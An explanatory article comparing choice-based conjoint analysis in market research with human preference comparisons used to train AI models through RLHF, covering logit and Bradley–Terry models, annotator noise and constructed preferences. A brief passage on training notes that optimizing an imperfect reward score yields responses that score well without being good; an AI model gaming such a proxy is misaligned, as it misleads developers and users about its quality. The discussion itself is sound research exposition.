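# What market research learned about eliciting preferences through forced choices, and what carries over to AI preference data

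## How choice surveys and AI preference comparisons work

Conjoint analysis is a survey method for estimating how much people value each feature of a product. Respondents judge whole products that differ in several features, and the researcher infers the weight of each feature from their judgements. In choice-based conjoint, now the most common form, respondents pick one option from a small set. Companies use the results to decide what to build and how much to charge.

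AI developers collect similarly structured data. They show a person two responses to the same request, ask which is better, and use many thousands of these answers to train a model towards the kind of response people favour. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers call the person who compares the responses an annotator, the equivalent of a survey respondent.

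Market researchers and AI developers both ask people to choose between options because what they want to measure is hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, but Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Market researchers have spent about five decades learning how such choices can mislead. For instance, respondents get tired, and they choose differently when nothing is at stake. Whether AI developers can use those lessons depends on how similar the two procedures are. The mathematics is nearly identical, but people compare very different things, and AI developers use the answers very differently.

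### A conjoint study, from attributes to part-worths

*The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) uses survey answers about a laptop bag that varied in price and nine features. Conjoint researchers call each thing that varies an attribute, and each value it can take a level. Every attribute of the bag had two levels. The price was $70 or $100. The bag came with or without a handle, a logo, a mesh pocket, a mobile phone holder, a holder for a PDA (a pocket organiser of the period) and a protective boot. Its size, colour and closure each had two versions.

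The first step is choosing the attributes, and mistakes here are hard to fix. If the survey leaves out something buyers care about, such as how long the bag will last, respondents guess at it from what they can see, and may choose the $100 bag because its price makes them think it is tougher.

Ten attributes with two levels each make 1,024 possible bags and more than half a million possible pairs. The researcher can show only a few of them, and picks them so that the attributes vary independently. In shops, better-equipped bags also cost more, so researchers can't separate the appeal of the features from the deterrent effect of the price using sales records alone. An orthogonal design avoids this problem by balancing every two attributes. For example, bags with a handle appear at $70 exactly as often as bags without one. *Note on Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser, 2015), a handout for business students,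 includes a design that covers sixteen two-level attributes with only 32 of the 65,536 possible products.

Showing fewer products works only if the handle adds the same value to a large bag as to a small one. If it does not, the smallest designs give wrong estimates and the error cannot be detected from the data, so a researcher who suspects such an interaction must show more products.

Then come the questions. A respondent sees two bags side by side, with perhaps three differences between them and an instruction to treat everything else as equal. About sixteen such questions were enough for the bag. (In one version of the survey a computer chose each question in the light of earlier answers; the figures below come from a version with fixed questions.)

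Each choice limits what the features can be worth to the respondent. Suppose one bag has a handle and costs $100, the other has no handle and costs $70, and the respondent takes the cheaper one. The handle is then worth less than $30 to that person. A choice among four options gives three such limits, one for each rejected option, and by Hauser's count sixteen of these questions give 48 limits per respondent. People are inconsistent and make mistakes, so some limits will contradict others. Researchers therefore don't treat the limits as strict, but use a statistical program to find the values that make the full set of choices most probable.

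Those values, called part-worths, are the estimated contributions of each attribute level to the value of the whole option. The following table gives the averages that Hauser and Toubia report for 88 respondents who each answered sixteen fixed questions. Respondents rated how strongly they preferred one bag to the other instead of just picking one, so the units are points on a rating scale. Part-worths from plain choices have different units, but people read them the same way.

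| Change in the bag | Part-worth | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $70 instead of $100 | 54.0 | $30.00 |
| Handle | 28.0 | $15.54 |
| Colour | 27.7 | $15.39 |
| Logo | 24.3 | $13.49 |
| Boot | 22.2 | $12.33 |
| Closure | 13.3 | $7.33 |
| Mobile phone holder | 11.2 | $6.23 |
| PDA holder | 9.4 | $5.21 |
| Mesh pocket | 7.3 | $4.07 |
| Size | 7.3 | $4.04 |

The price row lets us convert points into money. A saving of $30 is worth 54 points, so one point is worth about 56 cents and the handle, at 28 points, is worth about $15.50. If the maker can add a handle for less than that, it probably should. Hauser warns that the maker can't charge the full $15.50 extra, because rivals with similar bags will compete part of it away. Hauser also warns that an average can hide differences between buyers who would pay far more for a handle and others who would pay less than a dollar.

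For that reason researchers also want estimates for each person. Sixteen answers are few for estimating ten unknowns, so researchers usually use hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that estimates the population and every individual together and pulls each individual's part-worths towards the population average. In Hauser's judgement, the estimates for any single person remain very uncertain, but the method estimates the spread of tastes across the population precisely.

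The researcher can add up part-worths to value any bag, including bags that no respondent saw, and forecast how buyers would divide among the products on sale. MIT's business school used this method when it considered merging two programmes for executives. It asked potential students sixteen choice questions, loaded the part-worths of 354 of them into a spreadsheet, and let its planning committee test different programmes against imagined competitors. The new programme opened in June 2003. The laptop bag also went on sale, and *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (Toubia, Simester and colleagues, 2003) reports that sales of its features were consistent with the survey's predictions, a cleaner check than AI preference data usually get.

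### Where the survey method came from

Choice-based conjoint combines two ideas that marketing borrowed from other fields. Sawtooth Software's *A Short History of Conjoint Analysis* traces conjoint analysis to R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, and John Tukey, a statistician. In 1964 they proved that if a person's ranking of combinations meets certain consistency conditions, it is enough to measure the components: one can assign each component a number so that the sums reproduce the ranking. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought the idea into marketing in 1971, and for years afterwards respondents mostly ranked or rated product descriptions. Theyet-missing choice model came from econometrics, where Daniel McFadden published a statistical model of choices among several options in 1974. Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth joined the two in 1983. They kept the designed products of conjoint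 analysis, asked people to choose among them, and analysed the choices with McFadden's kind of model.

Choice surveys have since displaced rating surveys. Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint software, surveys its customers every year about their projects. Choice-based conjoint accounted for 35% of those projects in 2003 and, according to Sawtooth Software (2022), for 73% in the spring of 2022, when an adaptive form of choice survey made up another 14%. These figures cover only one vendor's customers, but the increase is too large to be an accident of who replied. The method is still in everyday commercial use. Sawtooth Software's 2025 research conference covered choice and conjoint analysis, pricing, and the use of AI in survey research. More than half a century after the paper with Green, Rao invited the company to write a chapter, *Sawtooth Software's Influence on the Conjoint Analysis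 Industry*, for the 2026 textbook *Applied Conjoint Analysis*.

### From a prompt to a trained AI system

An AI comparison starts with a prompt, the request a user types. Suppose a user asks which laptop bag to buy for cycling to work. The developer has a language model write two responses. Response A recommends one bag in two sentences. Response B is a page long, explains what to look for, and ends with a table. Both responses usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons of another model's writing are less useful for correcting this one.

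An annotator reads both responses and says which is better. In many interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used in its early work on Claude. These ratings of strength mostly go unused, because in that work and in others the developers reduced each answer to a record of which response won. Even if both responses are wrong, the annotator can prefer the less wrong one, and training can still use the answer.

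The developer then trains a reward model on these records, typically a language model with its last stage changed so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number instead of more text. Training adjusts the model until the responses annotators chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The model can then score responses nobody has compared, just as part-worths can be used to estimate the value of a bag no respondent saw.

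In the last step, developers train the language model itself. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because optimizing an imperfect score hard enough produces responses that score well but aren't good. Some developers skip the separate reward model by using methods such as the widely used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

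The cycle then repeats with new responses from the updated model. Meta collected the comparisons for Llama 2, released in 2023, in 14 stages.

Specialist vendors handle most of this work. Lambert describes a typical contract in which buyer and vendor first agree on long written instructions for the annotators, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to discard much of the early batches. An order of around $500,000 counts as small. Companies also collect comparisons from their own users. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two answers and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each request and uses people's selections in training.

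RLHF is now a standard part of building language models, but there is no public record of how much of the preference data still comes from people. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released its full set of human comparisons together with the methods used to collect them. Many smaller teams have another AI model do the comparing to save money. The largest developers use both people and AI models, in proportions they do not disclose. The survey literature therefore applies directly to the comparisons people make, and only indirectly to those made by AI models.

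### The formula they share

Behind both procedures stands the random utility model. It assumes that each option has some value to the person, that a random error shifts each value at the moment of choice, and that the person takes whichever option then comes out on top. The error covers everything from a lapse of attention to a passing mood. If the errors are independent and follow one particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value or Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing option A has a simple form known as the logit:

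P(A) = exp(V_A) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_C) + …]

Here V_A is the value of option A, which in a conjoint study is the sum of its part-worths, and exp(V_A) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power V_A. The denominator is a sum over all the options offered.

With only two options, dividing top and bottom by exp(V_A) leaves

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))]

and this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Only the difference between the two values matters. At a difference of zero the chance is one half, and it climbs along an S-shaped curve towards certainty as the difference grows. A Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences sets out the ancestry in its closing chapter, *Conclusion*: Louis Thurstone's work on comparative judgement in 1927, Bradley and Terry, a choice axiom that Luce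 stated in 1959, and McFadden. The same chapter calls the Bradley–Terry model the mathematical backbone of modern preference learning, Direct Preference Optimization included.

In a made-up example, the $30 price cut on the laptop bag has a part-worth of 1.5, the handle 0.8 and the mesh pocket 0.2, which are nearly in proportion to the estimates in the table. Bag A has the handle and the pocket and costs $100, so its value is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Bag B has neither and costs $70, so its value is 1.5. The difference is −0.5, and the formula gives the chance that a respondent picks bag A as 1 / [1 + exp(0.5)], or about 38%.

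Now run it backwards. A researcher who knows none of these values puts the pair to 100 similar people, and 38 of them choose bag A. The formula turned around is

V_A − V_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

where ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(0.38 / 0.62) is −0.49, close to the true −0.5. A hundred choices leave a margin of error of about 0.4 on either side, which is one reason why surveys need many respondents. In money, a difference of 0.5 comes to $10, since 1.5 units correspond to $30: the extras on bag A are worth $20 to these buyers and cost them $30.

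The reward model uses the same arithmetic. Suppose it gives the short answer about cycling bags a score of 2.1 and the long one 0.9. The difference of 1.2 implies a 77% chance that an annotator prefers the short answer. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks the short answer, the penalty is 0.26 and the scores barely change. If the annotator picks the long answer, the penalty is 1.46, and training raises the long answer's score and lowers the short one's. Elo chess ratings change after each game by essentially the same rule, with a win in place of a choice.

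The logit formula measures values relative to the size of the random error, so they have no unit of their own. Doubling how much people care about every attribute would make their choices more predictable in exactly the same way as halving their random error. A large part-worth can therefore reflect strong preferences or consistent choices. Survey researchers can partly solve this problem by dividing every part-worth by the one for price, which cancels the unknown unit and gives values in dollars. Comparisons of AI responses seldom include anything like a price, so a score difference of 1.2 still combines how much annotators cared with how consistently they answered.

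### Where the two kinds of data differ

The researcher chose in advance how the laptop bags would differ. The two answers about cycling bags differ in length, tone, layout, the bag they recommend and quite possibly accuracy, and nobody arranged for these to vary independently. The annotator's choice therefore does not show which difference decided it. Purchases in a shop pose the same problem, because the well-equipped bags also cost more. If fuller answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to give higher scores for length itself. Lambert lists verbosity and formatting habits among the known biases of preference data.

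Some AI data come closer to a designed survey. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish twice, once with the rule that every sentence must start with the letter g and once without it, and records the poem written under the rule as the winner. The developer therefore knows the intended difference in advance. But the developer sets the preference by constructing the pair this way, so no one chooses between the poems, and they still differ in other ways.

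AI comparisons also involve less repetition than choice surveys. The bag survey shows the handle on many different bags to many different people, so its part-worth is estimated from many choices. A particular pair of AI responses typically gets one judgement or a handful, so researchers can rarely go from "38 in 100 chose A" to a value difference for any single pair. The reward model has to make up for the missing judgements by treating similar texts alike, and researchers can't inspect what it treats as similar the way they can inspect a list of ten attributes.

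Conjoint researchers also estimate separate part-worths for each respondent, though these estimates are shaky. The standard reward model pools everyone into one score. Suppose 60% of annotators always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. The best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4 in favour of short answers. The difference would be the same if every annotator chose short answers 60% of the time. In the first case, a system trained on that score will regularly disappoint two people in five, and the score alone doesn't show this. The textbook chapter *Conclusion* says models should respect such differences between groups rather than average them away, and lists methods for doing so among the field's open problems.

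The two groups also answer somewhat different questions. A survey respondent reports a personal taste, such as whether they would like a handle, so no answer is wrong. A paid annotator applies the developer's instructions, which set priorities and settle difficult cases, and often judges a response to a request that someone else wrote. The resulting data mix the annotators' own preferences with what the developer told them to look for.

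The largest difference between conjoint studies and AI preference comparisons is how the estimates are used. A conjoint study produces a forecast of product shares. The products stay the same while the researcher computes it, managers weigh it against other things they know, and if a feature turns out to be worth less than the survey suggested, they will see it in the sales figures. A reward model's scores are used in training, which changes the model being evaluated. Any error that makes some kind of response score too high also makes that kind of response more common, and the next round of comparisons draws on the changed output.

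## Three views on whether the survey findings carry over

Researchers disagree about what an annotator's answer measures, and therefore about which errors to expect in it. Some think annotators work out much of their preference while answering, as survey respondents do (the construction view). Others think annotators already have stable values and report them with random mistakes (the noise view). It is also possible that annotators do a different job from respondents, closer to marking essays against a guide than to imagining a purchase (the different-task view).

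### The construction view

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets pay nine chips on average. Participants chose the two bets about equally often, but they put a higher price on the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

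If each bet had a single value in a person's mind, choosing and pricing would put the bets in the same order. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), explains the reversal by how people answer each question. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but that amount still strongly influences the final price. When they choose, they look mainly at the chances of winning and losing. A later experiment traced nearly two thirds of such reversals to people overpricing the long shot. Slovic points out that this result shows only that the two methods disagree, not which of them gives the true preference. AI developers therefore can't rely on it to show that choices are the sounder measure.

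Economists tried hard to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments, including the fact that psychologists had run them. They paid participants, had economists run the sessions, and still found reversals. Others raised the stakes or put the money on the desk. The reversals went away only in market experiments that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators make many judgments but rarely judge the same response twice, so they have little chance to notice when they contradict themselves.

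Slovic concludes that people construct their preferences on the spot, rather than reading them off a master list, when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. They may, for instance, rely on the most prominent attribute or ignore differences that seem minor. Slovic thinks the research fits the baseball umpire who says of pitches "they ain't nothing till I call them" better than one who calls them as he sees them or one who calls them as they are.

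John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed the same idea in *Behavioral Decision Research* (1992), and it soon reached marketing. In *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argued that consumers can process only limited information and often have no well-defined preferences, but instead build them in ways that depend on the task. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) argued in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* that measuring preferences is therefore more like architecture than archaeology, and that survey designers need a "building code" to prevent predictable faults.

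Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they made a decision and then returned to where they started, within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that unstable preferences are a problem for developers who collect a label once and train on it repeatedly.

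None of this research involved people who annotate data for AI. The case for applying it to them is that they do much the same thing as survey respondents. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, note that a labelling task resembles a web survey, with a prompt and a fixed set of answers. In both settings, a careful answer takes up to four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement, and matching it to one of the available answers. People can put less effort into any of these steps than the question needs, which survey researchers call satisficing. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, judge RLHF by the standards of survey research and find that it falls short. Among other problems, they find that developers do not properly define which population their annotators represent,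 or establish that the questions measure what they are supposed to.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply the construction view to AI in the most detail. They identify three assumptions behind RLHF: the annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and combining answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. AI researchers have mostly argued about the last one, for example over whether to average conflicting answers or keep them separate. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two come first, because no way of combining answers will help if the answers don't reflect preferences.

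One view draws on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same political questions months apart. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that they looked almost random. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Such answers, called non-attitudes, differ from constructed preferences, which people do hold, at least for the moment.

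Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples come from their analysis of two public datasets.

| Kind of answer | What the annotator does | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Scores a chatbot's routine greeting | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Builds a preference from whatever stands out | Scores a neutral answer about a celebrity, which can seem balanced or evasive | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
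| Measurement artefact | Misreads or misunderstands the task | Gives a middling score to a response that only repeats the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps not fully settled | Scores an AI's agreement with a political statement | Train on it and represent disagreement |

To tell them apart, the researcher checks whether an annotator gives the same answer on another day, when the wording changes, or when the responses swap places, and whether answers on related items fit together. These checks can miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may give consistent answers to different questions.

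Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because both produce inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues rely on the researcher to judge whether the content offers any plausible basis for a preference, and they acknowledge that the two kinds overlap strongly. Their data are also scores from 0 to 100 for single items, whereas most reward models learn from choices between two responses. Any of the four kinds may be common in one format and rare in the other.

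Their claim is narrower than their title might suggest. They accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than the other. They expect trouble with judgements on topics such as political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice, where developers most want to know what people value.

### The noise view

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), three statisticians, set out the noise view in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. As in the random utility model, they treat each answer as a noisy sign of an underlying value, so AI developers can use decades of statistical work on choice data. They recognize that annotators are subjective and differ from one another, but regard these as statistical problems to be tackled with better models, better-designed comparisons and better estimates of uncertainty.

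The first argument for this view is that lapses of attention and passing moods largely cancel out when many annotators' choices are averaged. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer about cycling bags to the long one. If 100 annotators compare the two, the share who choose the short answer will usually fall within 10 percentage points of 60%. With 10,000 annotators, it will usually fall within one point. A reward model can get a similar benefit by pooling across pairs that resemble each other.

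Statisticians can also model some errors that do not cancel. One way is to give each annotator two extra numbers in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(annotator i chooses A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(c_i + b_i(V_A − V_B)))]

Here A is the response on the left, and b_i measures how closely annotator i's choices follow the difference in value. Someone who clicks at random has a b_i near zero, so their answers hardly affect the estimated values. c_i measures the annotator's habit of picking a side regardless of content, and is positive for someone who favours the left. If the developer randomises which response goes on the left, they can use the model to estimate that habit and remove it from the scores. On this view, developers can estimate and subtract the biases that survey researchers have discovered.

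Ghafouri and colleagues consider this the best version of the standard approach, and they accept part of it. If an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, they regard this as a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. In the logit formula, it is a value difference of about 1.1. But they argue that extra parameters blur the distinction between answers that contain no information about values and answers that are informative only while the wording stays fixed, which need different treatment. They add that in one dataset the less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, so the errors leaned in one direction. Random error could explain some of this difference, however, because on a scale that stops at 100, careless ratings of plainly harmful content can err only downwards.

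The noise view is attractive partly because it comes with a practical test. The developer sets aside some comparisons, trains the reward model on the rest, and counts how often the model predicts the held-out choices. This can be done without first settling the psychology behind the choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, likewise define the goal of preference learning as accurate prediction for new pairs. If annotators chose at random, no model could reliably beat 50% on the held-out choices, so a model that reliably does better has found a real pattern in the answers.

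Pukdee and colleagues also prove what a Bradley–Terry model learns from unlimited data. If score differences can reproduce the true choice probabilities, the model recovers those probabilities for the kinds of pairs people compared. Otherwise, it learns the closest approximation that scores allow, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. For example, if 70% of annotators choose A over B, 70% choose B over C, and 70% choose C over A, no set of scores can reproduce those probabilities. When all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more comparisons makes the developer more certain of those equal scores but doesn't improve the predictions.

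The theorem concerns the probabilities of answers, not their causes, and the held-out test has the same limitation. Suppose the layout of the page makes the long answer about cycling bags look more thorough, so that only 55% of annotators choose the short one instead of 60%. Collecting ten thousand comparisons will make the estimate of 55% more precise, but it won't remove the layout's effect. The annotators in the held-out set saw the same layout, so a reward model that has learned its effect will predict their answers better. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" for this kind of reason, since developers want a better language model and predicting annotators is only a step towards it. Held-out accuracy can show that annotators' answers aren't meaningless, but it can't show that the answers express what annotators value.

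Some researchers combine the noise view with the construction view. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes annotators' judgements as survey measurements rather than direct observations of stable preferences. Yet when it reports experiments that change people's answers through training and wording, it assumes that people's underlying values stay fixed and only how they express them changes.

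### The different-task view

A respondent in the laptop bag survey reads a description and imagines buying the bag, whereas an annotator can read both responses in full. Biases that come from imagining a purchase, such as overstating what one would pay, therefore have no obvious counterpart in annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues have doubts about preference data, but they concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences.

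Eckman and colleagues favour using survey methods, but they list several ways in which labelling differs from a survey. A survey covers many different questions and ends when they run out, whereas labellers repeat the same kind of judgement and often decide when to stop. Survey researchers want to know what share of a population holds a view, while AI developers want to predict labels for unseen material. Labellers also seldom report on themselves, though Eckman and colleagues treat RLHF as a partial exception because it often asks for personal opinions.

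Written guidelines are the other part of the argument. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) gives three possible reasons why a developer should act on an annotator's judgement. Annotators may apply the developer's own judgement to cases the developer has no time for. They may provide evidence about facts or a community's standards. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

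Coyne's clearest example of annotators extending the developer's judgement is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. When annotators apply the developer's judgement, their answers can be wrong, and the developer can find the errors by comparing those answers with its own. Non-attitudes also matter less, because someone with no opinion on a political question may still be able to tell which response follows the instructions.

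This argument depends on how the developer selects and instructs its annotators. In the same year, Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement with its researchers. Those workers were much more like survey respondents. Even OpenAI's instructions, which told annotators to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, left room for doubt. Coyne argues that an annotator could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own idea of harm, and suggests that such vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. Outsiders can't easily check current practice because, as Lambert notes, labs normally keep their instructions private. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

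Coyne's distinction also affects what counts as an error. If annotators are supposed to reproduce the developer's judgement, disagreement between them suggests that someone made a mistake. If they represent the public, the same disagreement is part of what the developer set out to measure, and training on the majority answer discards it.

Guidelines help only if people read and apply them. Eckman and colleagues report that survey respondents tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the question. Tired annotators can also apply good guidelines badly. D'Alonzo and colleagues observe that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, but they conclude that RLHF is both survey research and content moderation and deserves scrutiny as both. The different-task view is therefore most convincing about biases that come from imagined purchases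 or unsettled personal tastes. It gives little reason to expect annotators to avoid biases that come from saving effort.

### Questions that evidence can answer

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions.

- Do annotators make more errors as their workload grows? Researchers can give people the same pairs early and late in a session. Survey experience suggests that tired people take more shortcuts, but annotators who repeat one kind of judgement may also get better at it.
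- Do the errors cancel? If they do, repeated answers to the same question will scatter evenly around a stable value, as the noise view requires. If they lean in one direction, averaging will preserve the lean.
- Do people choose differently when their choices have consequences? A researcher can compare annotators who only say which response is better with people who have to use the response they pick. A large gap would count against the idea that finished texts leave nothing to imagine.
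- Does presentation change the choice when the content stays the same? The construction view implies that rewording the question or rearranging the page will often matter, most of all where annotators have no settled opinion. Under the different-task view, clear guidelines should make the effect small.
- Does choosing later questions on the basis of earlier answers distort the estimates? AI developers can save money by asking for the comparisons from which the model would learn most. Eckman and colleagues note that survey researchers have been slow to adopt a similar method, partly because they worry that the order of questions affects the answers. A fair test compares adaptive questions with fixed ones on the same held-out choices.
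- Does training magnify the errors that remain? This requires measuring a bias twice, once in the annotators' choices and again in the output of the model trained on them. If the bias grows, even a small error that a market researcher could safely ignore may matter to an AI developer.

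## Stating what matters, rating options, or choosing between them

The simplest way to find out how much buyers value a handle on a laptop bag is to ask them. AI developers can also ask directly, and many chatbots already let users describe the answers they want. Developers can also give a model written principles as well as training it on comparisons. Market researchers have good reasons to distrust direct questions, but when they tested them against conjoint analysis, the results were much closer than those reasons would suggest.

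### Asking people what matters

In the self-explicated method, a respondent rates every level of an attribute, for example from 0 to 10, and then divides 100 points among the attributes by importance. Multiplying a level's rating by its attribute's points gives that level's part-worth. Suppose someone rates a bag with a handle 10 and a bag without one 0, rates the $70 price 10 and the $100 price 0, and gives 15 points to the handle and 30 to price. The handle then has a part-worth of 150 and the $30 saving has 300, so the researcher can work out that the handle is worth $15 to this person without showing them any pairs of bags.

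Other surveys ask people to rate the importance of each attribute separately, and people tend to call most of them important. Sawtooth Software's *Omitting the "Importance" Question* reports that, as a result, forecasts from the company's own survey program sometimes give critical attributes too little weight and trivial ones too much, especially when there are many attributes. The company therefore tried dropping the question in a commercial study with 20 attributes and around 1,500 respondents.

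"How important is price?" is also vague. The survey compares $70 with $100, but a respondent may be thinking of bags that range from $20 to $500. Researchers can fix this by asking how much it would matter to move from the worst level in the survey to the best. However, Sawtooth Software's *Customizing the "Importance" Question* concedes that respondents may have a hard time understanding that version.

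When people say directly what matters to them, some of their answers flatter them too much. In a study Montgomery published in 1986, MBA students ranked salary sixth in importance when asked directly, but it came first in the weights from a conjoint analysis. People can also count the same thing twice. A car buyer might give points to fuel consumption and more points to economy, although both concern the same money. A buyer choosing between two whole cars may notice the overlap, and has to give up one thing to get another.

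### Where direct questions held up

Researchers usually compare the methods by how well each predicts a respondent's judgements of products not used to estimate the part-worths. By 1990, three such studies had found that conjoint analysis with whole products predicted better than direct questions, and two had found the opposite. Another found a small advantage for direct questions that could have been due to chance. Hybrid surveys, which ask direct questions and then show a few whole products, predicted better than direct questions alone in six of seven comparisons, but worse than ordinary conjoint analysis in five of the seven.

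In a later experiment, researchers used direct questions to find each person's most important attributes, ran a conjoint study on just those attributes, and combined the two sets of answers. The direct answers alone predicted slightly better than the combination, even though the design had seemed certain to favour conjoint analysis. Again, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches* (Sattler and Hensel-Börner, 2007) attributes the popularity of conjoint analysis partly to its "presumed superiority" over simpler and cheaper methods.

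The number of attributes explains some of this. With six or fewer, people can take in a whole product. With ten or more, they start to simplify, for instance by looking at only two or three attributes, so their choices reveal little about the rest. Direct questions avoid this overload by asking about one attribute at a time. That could help with AI responses, which differ in far more than ten ways, but a direct question needs an attribute that the researcher can name and the respondent can recognize, and nobody has a list of such attributes for AI responses.

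What people do before they answer may also matter. Hauser, Dong and Ding suggest in *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* that consumers need to do tasks that make them reflect on their preferences before what they say in an open conversation is a reliable guide. A user who types two lines into a settings page has not done such a task.

### The way of asking changes the answer

All these tests assess direct questions by how well they match people's judgements of whole products. But asking people to choose is only one way to elicit preferences, and other ways produce a different order of preference. The casino experiment in which gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other followed a series of laboratory studies reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971).

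- The safer bet has a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Its average payoff is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- The long shot has a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Its average payoff is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

Suppose a student chooses the safer bet over the long shot, but later says the lowest price at which they would sell is $3.88 for the safer bet and $7.50 for the long shot. (These made-up prices differ from the average payoffs by as much as participants' prices did on average.) No single set of values can produce both answers, because the choice implies that the safer bet is worth more to the student, while the prices imply that the long shot is worth almost twice as much.

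Lichtenstein and Slovic ran three versions. The table gives the share of choices that the same people's prices later contradicted.

| Version | Participants | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Imagined bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Bets played for money, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

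The contradictions lean heavily in one direction, which counts against the view that people report stable values with random mistakes, because carelessness should have produced contradictions in both directions. In the largest experiment, participants also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet on a scale from 1 to 4. Those who chose the safer bet averaged 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when they did not, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets. An AI developer would therefore not remove this kind of inconsistency by discarding weak preferences.

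The version with buying prices shows that the contradictions arose because people looked at different attributes when choosing a bet than when pricing it. It used 49 pairs of bets that differed in how much people could win and lose. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safer bet, the more people chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the possible loss had no such effect on the prices. The size of the long shot's prize affected the prices (0.55) but had practically no effect on the choices (−0.03).

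Something similar happens with ordinary products. Suppose a buyer cares more about durability than price. One bag lasts ten years and costs $100, and another lasts six years. In a procedure called matching, a researcher asks what price would make the six-year bag equally attractive, and the buyer says $60. The buyer should then prefer the six-year bag at $50. Yet when choosing between the two bags at $100 and $50, the buyer may well take the ten-year one. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, called this the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when matching.

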